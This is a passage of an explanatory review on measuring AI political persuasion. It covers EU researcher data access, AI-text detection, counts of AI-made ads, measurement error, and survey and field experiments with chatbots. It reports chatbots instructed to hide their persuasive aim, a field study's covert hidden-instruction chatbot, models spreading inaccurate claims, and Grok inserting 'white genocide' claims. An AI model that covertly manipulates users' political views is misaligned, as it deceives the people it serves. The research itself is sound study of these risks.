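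The strongest legal right to data comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from services with more than 45 million users in the EU. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes both. For public data, such as public posts, researchers apply to the company. For non-public data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interests, can protect the data and need it to study risks to the EU. The regulator in the country where the company is established makes the decision. For most large platforms, that country is Ireland.

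The route to non-public data matters most for measuring exposure, because it could in principle give researchers records of who saw what. It could also give them data from the companies' own tests, in which different users see different versions of a feature. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that researchers have asked for this test data. If a company assigned the versions at random and one of them changed how much political content people saw, the company would already have run much of the experiment this field needs.

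So far the route has given researchers no data. The rules took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September Bruns reported from a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS that regulators had approved none. The companies must also publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller found these superficial, so applicants have to guess what to ask for. A project that compares several platforms needs a separate application for each.

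Access to public data is further along but varies by platform. Bruns reports elsewhere that X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. The Commission fined X, partly over researcher access. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* explains that the Commission treated charges for public data as an unlawful restriction, particularly where the company offers researchers no alternative. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's compliance plan on 16 July 2026 and gave the company six months to carry it out.

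The DSA now also covers ChatGPT, which the Commission classed as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI has the same duty to give researchers access. Conversations are not public, so researchers who want them will presumably have to use the slower route. Researchers outside the EU may apply, but access is for research on risks to the EU, so a study of how chatbots affected American voters would have trouble qualifying. In the US, a bill on researcher access is back before the Senate.

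### Finding out what is AI-made and who is behind it

Whether AI made something is a separate question from whether it belongs to a covert operation. People wrote most of the posts in the IRA's covert operation. In *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, Dale Leal (2026) describes an AI-made video that shows James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, rewriting the Book of Genesis. His opponent's campaign published it openly, with a notice about AI twenty seconds in.

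For text, researchers usually use a detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. Early detectors were poor. OpenAI's, released in January 2023, caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and the company withdrew it six months later. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays from an English exam for foreign students, and the detectors wrongly flagged 61% on average. Commercial products have improved greatly since. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas tested three of them and an open-source program. The best, Pangram, had error rates near zero in both directions, even on passages of 50 words or fewer, and it could keep wrong flags below 0.5% without losing accuracy.

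Those results are encouraging, but they come from a corpus where the testers knew the source of each text. Language models have changed several times since then, and an operator can test drafts against a detector before posting them. A post that a model drafted and a person rewrote also has no correct label.

Images and video may carry a provenance mark, a signal that the generating software leaves in the file. PolitiFact used Google's chatbot Gemini to check for one in a picture that the governor of Texas posted in June 2026, which appeared to show Talarico as a woman. The check found that "most or all" of the picture came from Google's AI tools or had gone through them. A positive result is strong evidence that AI was used, but a negative one means little, because the picture may come from a company that adds no mark or the copy checked may have lost its mark.

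Attributing posts to an operation relies on evidence such as payments, logins and accounts that act together. Platforms have this evidence and can see who read a post, but not who or what wrote it. AI companies see the instructions that operators type but not who reads the resulting posts, so a list of people who read AI-written propaganda would need records from both. Both also report only the operations they catch, so their reports probably overrepresent careless ones.

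Researchers without such records have to work from the content. Kim and colleagues built a dictionary of terms from known Russian ads and used it to find 59,771 ads that discouraged voting, for example by calling for a boycott or giving false voting instructions. They report an accuracy of 0.93, apparently the share of flagged ads that fitted their definition. If so, about 4,200 of the flagged ads did not fit it, and the figure doesn't measure how many ads discouraging voting the dictionary missed. The dictionary also doesn't identify the sponsors. None of them had reported to the federal election or tax authorities, but neither had many sponsors other than the IRA.

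### Counting AI-made political ads

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted AI-made ads during the 2026 midterm campaign. In May it found 33, with about $20 million spent on them. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending by 4 September. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) puts the total at 220 ads by mid-October. Xinhua reports that comparable spending in the 2024 campaign was $50,000.

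The project calls its count an underestimate because it has no reliable way to find these ads. Its staff follow news reports, search for ads with an AI disclaimer and watch for images that look artificial. No federal law requires a disclaimer, and 69% of the 164 ads had none, so a search for disclaimers alone would have found only about 51. Looking for artificial images becomes less effective as the images improve, and it can't detect scripts written by a language model.

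The spending figure could mislead in the other direction, because it includes the whole cost of showing ads that AI tools may have only partly made. It is also only about 1.4% of the more than $10 billion that Dale Leal gives for all campaign advertising. The count is also of little use for measuring indirect influence. Republican or pro-Republican sponsors paid for 80% of the 164 ads and pro-Democratic sponsors for 11%, which leaves about 15 ads from other sponsors, only some of them purely about issues. The count excludes posts and chatbot replies.

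### What detection errors do to an estimate

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people saw AI-made posts about immigration, and a researcher uses a detector to work out who they were. The detector correctly identifies 70% of those 100 people and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900.

| | Exposed | Not exposed | Total | Share exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 45 | 115 | 60.9% |
| Not flagged | 30 | 855 | 885 | 3.4% |

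Only about 61% of the flagged group saw the posts. If seeing them moves opinion by 0.10 SD, the flagged group's average moves by 0.0609 SD and the other group's by 0.0034 SD. The difference between the groups is 0.0575 SD, a little over half the true effect. The researcher would need about three times as many people to keep the same statistical power.

This problem is much worse when the content is rare. If 10 people in 1,000 saw the posts, the same detector flags 7 of them along with about 50 others, and an effect of 0.10 SD would be measured as 0.012 SD. The 5% error rate is also harder to achieve than it looks, because it applies to people, but detectors classify individual posts. If a detector errs independently on 5% of posts, someone who reads 20 posts, all written by humans, has a 64% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. To wrongly flag only 5% of such readers, the detector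 would have to err on about 0.25% of posts.

A researcher who knows the error rates can undo the shrinkage by dividing 0.0575 by the difference between the two shares, 0.575. This works only if the errors are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the detector tends to flag angry posts, and the 45 people it wrongly flags were already 0.3 SD more hostile to immigration than the others. The comparison then gives about 0.17 SD, well above the true effect. Even if the posts had no effect, the comparison would give 0.12 SD. So researchers can't safely make the common assumption that measurement error only shrinks an estimate.

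Even in a randomized experiment, detector errors can bias the estimated effect among the exposed, because researchers calculate it by dividing the assignment effect by the measured rise in exposure. The assignment effect itself is protected by randomization and requires no measure of exposure. In the earlier invented example, dividing a 0.15-point fall in turnout by a 30-point rise in exposure gave 0.5 points. With this detector, the researcher would measure a rise of only 19.5 points and get 0.77. The errors inflate the estimate here, although they shrink it when a researcher compares flagged and unflagged people.

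### Opinions, intentions and money

Most studies measure outcomes by asking people questions. Issue scales measure how much people agree with statements about topics such as immigration, and they can detect small changes. Vote intention is more closely related to election results but less sensitive to change, because most people have chosen a side long before a study begins. No record can confirm the intentions people report.

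Studies of content aimed at both sides need to measure polarisation. For example, left-wing participants might average 40 on a 100-point immigration scale and right-wing participants 60. If the groups are the same size and the posts move the first to 38 and the second to 62, the overall average stays at 50 while the gap grows from 20 points to 24. Another common measure of polarisation is how warmly people say they feel towards each party, from 0 to 100. The gap in opinions and feelings towards the parties can change separately, so a study that measures only one may miss a change in the other.

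Participants who have just read an argument for open borders may guess what the study is about and give the answer they think the researcher wants. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2019) replicated five experiments and told some participants what the researchers expected to find, which did not change the results. Even paying people to confirm the hypothesis had no consistent effect. But those were short online surveys, and a person who has chatted with an assistant for weeks may be more inclined to please it. Researchers can lower the risk by asking about opinions in a survey that seems unrelated, or some days later.

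Actions that require people to give something up are harder to fake. Participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* donated real money, but it came from a £1 bonus they had just received, which is very different from giving a campaign money they already had.

Dropout can make arguments appear to change opinions when they haven't. About 19% of the people in the experiment by Velez and colleagues did not answer the final survey. That does little harm if the same kinds of people leave both groups. But if the arguments drive away an extra 5% of the group assigned to receive them, and those who leave were 0.5 SD more opposed to the policy than average, the rest of the group will look 0.026 SD more favourable although nobody has changed their mind. The effect in that experiment was 0.034 SD. Researchers can compare dropout between the groups and the earlier opinions of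 the people who left, but they can't observe what those people think now.

### Turnout records

Some people tell surveys they voted when they didn't. If turnout is 65% and 20% of non-voters claim to have voted, a survey will show turnout of 72%. This error can also bias a comparison between people who saw the content and people who didn't. For example, posts about how no politician deserves a vote might make abstaining less embarrassing, so that only 18% of the non-voters who saw them claim to have voted. The survey would then show turnout 0.7 percentage points lower among people who saw the posts, even if the posts hadn't stopped anyone from voting.

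State voter files avoid this problem, but researchers have to find their participants in them. Kim and colleagues recruited from a survey company's permanent panel, so the company already had participants' names, birth dates and addresses. The company and TargetSmart, a firm that collects voter files, returned the turnout records without these personal details. They accepted a match only if every detail was identical. Strict matching avoids giving a participant a stranger's voting record, but it misses people who have moved or changed their surname.

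A person missing from the file may not have voted, or may have voted under details that did not match. Counting all of them as non-voters understates turnout. Kim and colleagues instead estimated the missing values with PU-learning, a statistical method for data in which only the positive cases are certain. Here, those cases were the people whose votes appeared in the files. The resulting turnout estimate was close to the national figure of 65%.

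That is a useful check on the average, but a study of influence depends on the difference between exposed and unexposed people. Suppose 65% of both groups voted, and the researcher counts everyone without a match as a non-voter. If the match misses 10% of the unexposed voters and 12% of the exposed ones, perhaps because advertisers aimed at young people who move often, recorded turnout will be 58.5% among the unexposed and 57.2% among the exposed. Matching errors alone would produce this 1.3-point gap, which is more than twice the half-point effect in the imaginary state.

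## Survey experiments with messages and conversations written by language models

Survey experiments avoid most of these recording problems. The researcher shows participants the content, so she knows who saw it, and she asks for their opinions in the same questionnaire. Most of the evidence on how well language models persuade people about political issues comes from these experiments, but a paid survey is very unlike an election campaign.

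### One experiment from recruitment to follow-up

The largest of these experiments are three studies that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025 and reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). They preceded Hackenburg's petition experiments, described earlier. The researchers recruited adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each person first wrote a few sentences about what they would change in the world. GPT-4 checked that the answer made sense, and anyone whose answer didn't could not continue.

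The software then randomly assigned each participant a policy, such as cutting British carbon emissions to net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated on scales from 0 to 100 how much they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. They also explained their views in their own words.

Participants were then randomly assigned to groups. In the first study, 75% talked to a model that argued for the policy, 5% read a 200-word message, and 20% formed the control group. Most of the control group also talked to a model, but about a non-political topic. In the later studies, these topics included cats, working from home and iPhones. The persuading models were instructed to hide their aim and to strengthen the support of people who already agreed. Participants could stop after two turns without losing pay, but the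 conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

Afterwards everyone rated the policy again, and the researchers explained that an AI had written the messages. A month later they asked people from the first study the same questions again. The effect is the difference between the average opinions of the persuaded group and the control group, adjusted for what people thought beforehand. Comparing each person's answers before and after would not be enough, because answers change when people are asked the same question twice, even if nobody has tried to persuade them.

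The researchers report effects in percentage points, meaning points on the 0–100 scale rather than shares of people. An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. The total of 76,977 participants counts people once for each study they joined, and 42,357 different people took part. The researchers had already told returning participants that the models were trying to persuade them, which may have made them a little more wary.

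### Single messages

Earlier experiments followed much the same steps but used a single text instead of a conversation. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues started with six articles that investigators had traced to covert Russian or Iranian campaigns. They had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, write articles making the same points, and tested both kinds on 8,221 Americans. Among people who had not read an article, 24% agreed with its main claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version.

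*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) tested arguments about policies such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban in three experiments with 4,829 people. The control group read a neutral text. The models' messages moved support by a few points on a 0–100 scale, about as much as messages written by ordinary people. The experiments established that a language model could replace a human writer with little loss of persuasive effect. They could not test conversations, which a human writer cannot hold with thousands of readers at once.

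### How large the effect is, and how much is left after a month

Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points across all the conditions they tested. It moved opinion by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the policy, presumably because they had further to move.

The chat was more persuasive than the 200-word text, by 2.9 points with OpenAI's GPT-4o and by 3.6 points with the larger GPT-4.5. Argyle and colleagues had found that interactive messages were not clearly better than a generic one. The most likely reason for the disagreement is sample size, since a difference of 3 points is easy to miss in a smaller experiment.

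The follow-up results are less favourable to conversation. The table shows the effects of GPT-4o among people who answered both surveys in the first study, where participants had two conversations on different policies.

| What people received | Effect straight afterwards | Effect a month later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 8.80 points | 3.17 points | 36% |
| Second conversation | 8.99 points | 3.75 points | 42% |
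| 200-word message | 6.05 points | 3.00 points | 50% |

The researchers describe the change as durable, and an effect of 3 points one month after a nine-minute chat is more than many political scientists would have expected. But by then, conversation had almost no advantage over text. The estimates are imprecise (the interval for the message runs from 1.5 to 4.5 points), so conversation may still have had a small advantage. If it did not, cheap text that reaches many people could matter more by election day than a chatbot that reaches a few.

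The one-month figures may also slightly understate the effects of real campaigns. At the end of the first session, the researchers told participants about the attempt to persuade them and encouraged them to reflect on it, which a propagandist would not do.

### What makes a model more persuasive

The three studies compared 19 models and varied how the researchers trained and instructed them. Each figure below is the amount that a factor added to the effect of a conversation.

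| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the main training | 1.59 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Picking the most persuasive of many draft replies, open models | 2.32 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 |

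Model size mattered less than many people had feared. The figure of 1.59 points comes from all the models together, but among those that companies had finished training with their own methods, the researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasion. By outside estimates, Grok 3 took about 12 times as much computing power to train as GPT-4o, but it moved opinion by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the newer version of GPT-4o.

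The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, but they differed in post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learnt from its main body of text. OpenAI has not said what it changed, so the cause of the 3.5-point gain is unknown.

The researchers also did their own post-training. Training open models to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study made them almost no more persuasive. The researchers had more success with a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that they trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move a participant. At each turn, the model talking to the participant drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, according to the preprint of the paper. That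 matched the older GPT-4o. Anyone can download a Llama model, so safeguards at the large companies would not stop a determined operator from using the same method.

Personalisation added no more than a point to the persuasive effect, even when the models were given information such as a participant's age, party, education and reasons for their opinion. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear gain from tailored messages. These results suggest that an argument which persuades one person tends to persuade others, and that fears of individually targeted propaganda are somewhat exaggerated, at least for a single conversation. An operator could still use personal data to decide whom to contact, which these experiments did not test.

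The researchers think that the models persuade people mainly by presenting facts. They compared eight instructions, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views first. The instruction to present facts and evidence worked best, and appealing to moral values worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions that led models to make more checkable claims tended to produce larger effects, by about 0.3 points per claim.

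That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of claims is a mediator. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction may also have changed the tone or order of the argument. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight instructions its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

### More persuasive and less accurate

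The proportion of claims that were accurate also fell, so the larger number of claims does not fully explain the errors. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted those that scored above 50 as accurate. By this measure, 81% of all claims were accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was also about 13 points less accurate than the older version, which was much less persuasive.

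The researchers then used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, based on the language model, training and instructions used in each. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed. The language models made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of which were inaccurate.

The evidence suggests that falsehoods do not persuade people better than accurate claims. In one condition, the researchers told a large Llama model to invent evidence whenever that would help. Its claims became slightly less accurate, and its effect on opinion fell by 0.7 points, though this difference could be due to chance. Inaccuracy therefore seems to be a side effect of producing many claims quickly, but listeners still end up with false beliefs.

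Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages, and their scores agreed well with the automated ones (a correlation of 0.84). But all 198 came from the older GPT-4o, and nobody checked whether the automated ratings were equally good for the models with the worst scores.

### Do the companies' models differ?

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared models from four companies on two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and lower state college tuition for immigrants without legal status. They measured the share of people who took a given side, so their effects are actual percentage points.

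In the first of two experiments, in August 2025, some participants watched a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds instead of chatting with a model. On immigration, the video raised support by 13.5 points and the models raised it by 20.3. An earlier experiment by the same team and others, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), had found no significant difference between chatbots and human persuasion, so the newer models seem to have become more persuasive than humans. But participants spent longer with the chatbot than with the video. The model wrote 614 words in the median conversation, which take two or three minutes to read, and a campaign that could hold a voter's attention for that long might show four videos.

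The minimum-wage comparison is even weaker because a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page. The researchers had to use an estimate from their earlier experiment and adjust it for differences between the two groups of participants.

The second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants, and every chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

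| Model | Overall | Plain instruction to persuade | Instruction to use facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The gap between Claude, which ranked first, and Grok, which ranked last, is probably real. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, Claude's effect was 6 points larger than Grok's, about three times the standard error of the difference. The effects of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 are too close to rank. The order also depends on the instruction, since GPT-5 came first when the researchers simply told it to persuade.

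GPT-5 lost almost half its effect when it had to use facts, which contradicts the idea that models are generally persuasive because they use facts. Chen and colleagues had another model rate each conversation for ten techniques, and found that citing sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people changed their views. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest relationship. But the change in views could easily have led to the suggestion, because a model may suggest a phone call once the participant has started to agree.

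Another study also suggests that facts matter for persuasion. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the leading candidates in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and told some of the models not to use facts or evidence. This instruction reduced the persuasive effect from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Chen and colleagues reply that a model forbidden to mention facts could simply argue badly. Both results can be true, because a model without facts persuades poorly but current models already use plenty of them. Pushing for more makes some models more persuasive and others less.

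### A ballot question compared with candidates

Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment closely related to indirect influence. In 2024 Massachusetts held a vote on legalising certain psychedelic drugs. The researchers asked 501 people how they would vote, on a scale from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes), and then assigned them to chat with a model. People who answered below 20 or above 80 talked either to a model that argued against their view or to a control model. Everyone else talked to a model that argued for either yes or no.

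| Experiment | Groups compared | People | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot question, strong opponents | Persuading model and control | 99 | 14.8 |
| Ballot question, strong supporters | Persuading model and control | 209 | 5.6 |
| Ballot question, everyone else | Two opposing models | 193 | 22.7 |
| US president, 2024 | Two opposing models | 2,306 | 2.9 |
| Canadian election, 2025 | Two opposing models | 766 | 10.0 |
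| Polish president, 2025 | Two opposing models | 523 | 9.9 |

A comparison between two opposing models adds their effects together, so 22.7 points corresponds to roughly 11 from each if the effects were equal. The figures for candidates come from the same kind of comparison, and on that basis the conversations moved opinion on psychedelics about eight times as far as they moved preferences between Harris and Trump.

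The contrast overstates the difference between issues and candidates because the ballot figure excludes everyone with a strong opinion, while the presidential figure includes them. Most voters in 2024 already knew a lot about Donald Trump, but many had probably never thought about psychedelics. The Canadian and Polish results suggest that familiarity matters more than whether the subject is a person or a policy. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", though larger than one would expect from campaign ads.

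Changing people's opinions about psychedelics also changed their opinions about drugs in general. Among people without strong views on the ballot question, those who had talked to the yes model ended up 8.9 points more favourable to legalising drugs in general than those who had talked to the no model. For cannabis, on which people had presumably made up their minds, the difference was 2.6 points and could have been due to chance. To affect a candidate's vote indirectly, the change in opinions about drugs would have to change opinions about crime, and then about a party. The experiment measured no outcomes concerning candidates, so it shows only the first step, from psychedelics to drugs.

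The presidential experiment provides a little evidence about issues, although its conversations named the candidates. Half the participants discussed the policy issue that mattered most to them, and the other half discussed a personal quality such as integrity. The gap between the opposing models works out to about 3.8 points for policy and 2 points for character.

### Persuasion that nobody announces

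The researchers who ran the election experiments report that they told American participants the study was about how people and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral. They revealed only afterwards that it had been instructed to persuade. Accounts of such experiments often assume instead that participants knew the chatbot's purpose, and a press summary from Nature Asia (2025) gives this as a reason for caution about the election experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants did not learn whether their partner was a person or a machine.

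So researchers in this field normally hide their intentions from participants. But participants could see the arguments, and someone who has spent several turns hearing why Harris deserves her vote can guess the purpose.

Writing assistants can make persuasion harder to notice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set to favour one side. They wrote more in favour of that side, and their answers in a later questionnaire leaned the same way. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested similar assistants on political subjects such as the death penalty. Most participants did not notice that the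 suggestions were slanted, and warning them did not stop the suggestions from shifting their views.

### A warning before the conversation

A warning seems to help protect people against persuasion by chatbots that argue openly. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some participants a short paragraph before their chat. It explained that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may then emphasise one side of an issue. The control group saw no warning.

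Among 1,992 people who discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, the warning reduced the final shift by 1.8 points on a 0–100 scale. Among 1,216 people who discussed one of fifteen subjects with Grok 4.5, it reduced the shift by 3.2 points, with an interval that just reached zero. Also telling some people in this second group which side the model would take made no detectable difference. Participants' general trust in AI hardly changed.

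Orchinik and Rand's main result is that warnings cut persuasion by 48%, but that number depends on the averaging method. They calculated a percentage reduction for each subject and combined the percentages. When they combined the reductions in points instead, they got 2.1 points, a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift among people without a warning. The two methods weight the studies differently, and with only two studies there is no strong reason to prefer either.

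Some of the 8.4-point change may not be due to persuasion. The model pushed people with low scores upwards and people with high scores downwards, and extreme answers tend to move towards the middle anyway when people answer a second time. If persuasion accounted for less than 8.4 points, the warning removed a larger share of its effect than the 8.4-point figure implies.

Participants read the warning moments before the chat, in a study that was plainly about AI. Some may have reported less change because they had just learnt that a sensible person would resist. A notice that someone clicked past months ago would probably offer less protection. In the Canadian election experiment, Lin and colleagues found smaller effects among people who trusted AI less, which is some evidence that wariness protects people even without a warning. They found this by searching through many traits after the experiment,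 so it needs a separate test.

### From a survey to an election

Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had signed up for a paid study and passed a writing test, and the survey page offered them nothing else to do. The researchers call this perhaps the most important limit on their results. They also point out that participants kept talking long after earning their fee, which suggests that they found the conversations interesting. But a campaign can't pay every voter to listen, and the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best may be the hardest to get people to have.

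In the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee made a related complaint about the election experiments, that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments. Random assignment does not remove this problem, because everyone in both groups was willing. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their sample to match the British population by age, sex and education, and the results barely changed, but this weighting can't correct for an interest in talking to chatbots. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot's effect was far smaller in everyday use than in one open conversation during a survey.

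In most of these experiments, participants hear from only one side, whereas voters in a real campaign also hear from the opponent and from friends who disagree with them. Lin and colleagues used two opposing models, but each participant talked to only one. If both sides of an election used equally good chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect might cancel out, but that is a guess. An experiment could test it by having some participants talk to both chatbots.

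The researcher usually chooses the subject as well. For their first study, Hackenburg and colleagues picked ten policies, partly because public support for them was moderate, which left room for opinions to change. They then added 697 more, drawn from British polls and suggestions by GPT-4o, so they did not rely on a few convenient topics. But many participants, given a random policy, must have discussed something they had hardly considered, whereas people often made up their minds years ago on the issues that decide their votes. The small American effect came from conversations about issues that participants had themselves named as important, so it may be the better guide to a presidential election.

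Participants also gave their second opinion within minutes of the first, when they could remember their earlier answers and the argument was fresh. The researchers' main response to this problem is to survey people again later, and it is a good one. In Britain, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that about a third remained in the American election experiment. The British evidence is stronger because it compares the randomly assigned groups again a month later. For the American figure, the researchers estimated what fraction of each person's immediate change remained, then applied that fraction to the original effect. About 16% of the American participants did not complete the follow-up, and the researchers checked their result by assuming that those people had returned completely to their old opinions.

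Suppose that in the imaginary state with 4 million adults, 2% of them have one conversation about immigration with a chatbot a month before an election. If the chatbot moves 15% of these 80,000 people to the other side of the issue, as the models of late 2025 did in a survey, 12,000 people change sides. If 40% of that effect lasts until election day, 4,800 of them still hold the new opinion. The 2% is invented, and the result depends on it more than on anything the experiments measured. At 0.1%, only 240 people would still hold the new opinion on election day. It is unknown how many of those people would then choose a different candidate.

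## Field experiments in ordinary use

Survey experiments ensure that participants discuss the issue being studied, but outside a survey, someone can use a chatbot every day for months and never mention immigration. Field experiments account for this because researchers assign the content and then leave people to chat or scroll much as they normally would. Three large field experiments come close to measuring indirect influence. One tested a chatbot that argued covertly, another paid young Americans to follow social media creators, and a third removed political ads from people's feeds.

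### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a company could achieve by quietly telling its chatbot to argue about a policy only when the subject came up naturally.

The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and image tools. It ran on the language model DeepSeek V3.2, and users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants could import a summary of their preferences from the chatbot they normally used. They then spent four weeks getting used to the new one and received small payments for tasks such as planning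 a trip. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

On 4 August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot throughout.
- 632 people used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

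The hidden instruction told the chatbot to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. In those conversations, it should mention basic income in passing, at most once, and add one or two sentences for or against it. If no natural opening came, it should not raise the subject. A second model checked whether each mention sounded forced, and the software deleted any forced closing paragraph before the participant saw it. During these eight weeks, every participant earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

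The researchers chose basic income because they expected opinions about it to change easily. Few Americans have firm views on it, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. It also comes up more naturally in chatbot conversations than most policies do, since people often ask about work and money.

### How often the argument got through

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then changed the service for all three groups, adding an economics story to the daily news digest and suggestions on the home page for conversations about money and the economy. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to 60% of the covert group in at least one conversation. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

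People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each. On average, the chatbot mentioned basic income in roughly 2.2 of them and argued its assigned side in only 1.2. It was worse at arguing against the policy, because it often listed the benefits before expressing doubts. Most participants already supported basic income, so the chatbot had instructions to argue against it with 903 of the 1,422 people in the covert group.

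### What happened to opinions

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of basic income, in SDs | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, treated as a vote | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Agreement that the chatbot was "trying to persuade me", in SDs | 0.13 | 1.55 |
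| Agreement that it felt biased, in SDs | 0.12 | 1.28 |

Brackets show 95% intervals, and the covert column reports assignment effects. One open conversation shifted opinions roughly ten times as much as eight weeks of covert argument.

The researchers call the covert effect statistically significant because it passed the one-sided test they had committed to in advance (p = 0.025). In a two-sided test, it would be at the usual 5% threshold. The data fit an effect of zero about as well as one of 0.07 SD, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that the covert effect was small than that it existed.

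The effect also showed no sign of building up gradually. Seven weekly surveys included one of the three questions about basic income, and the estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, none of them distinguishable from zero. However, two-thirds of the group had heard nothing about basic income for most of that time, which weakens this evidence against accumulation.

### Rare exposure or weak messages

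The covert effect could be small because few people encountered the argument or because it had little effect on those who did. Rare exposure does not seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, the effect among the exposed would be close to the 0.36 SD of the open conversation, but it was 0.068 SD.

The tenfold gap therefore has two parts. Assignment raised exposure by only 51 percentage points, which accounts for a factor of about 2 (1 ÷ 0.51). A smaller effect on the people who encountered the argument accounts for a factor of about 5 (0.36 ÷ 0.068).

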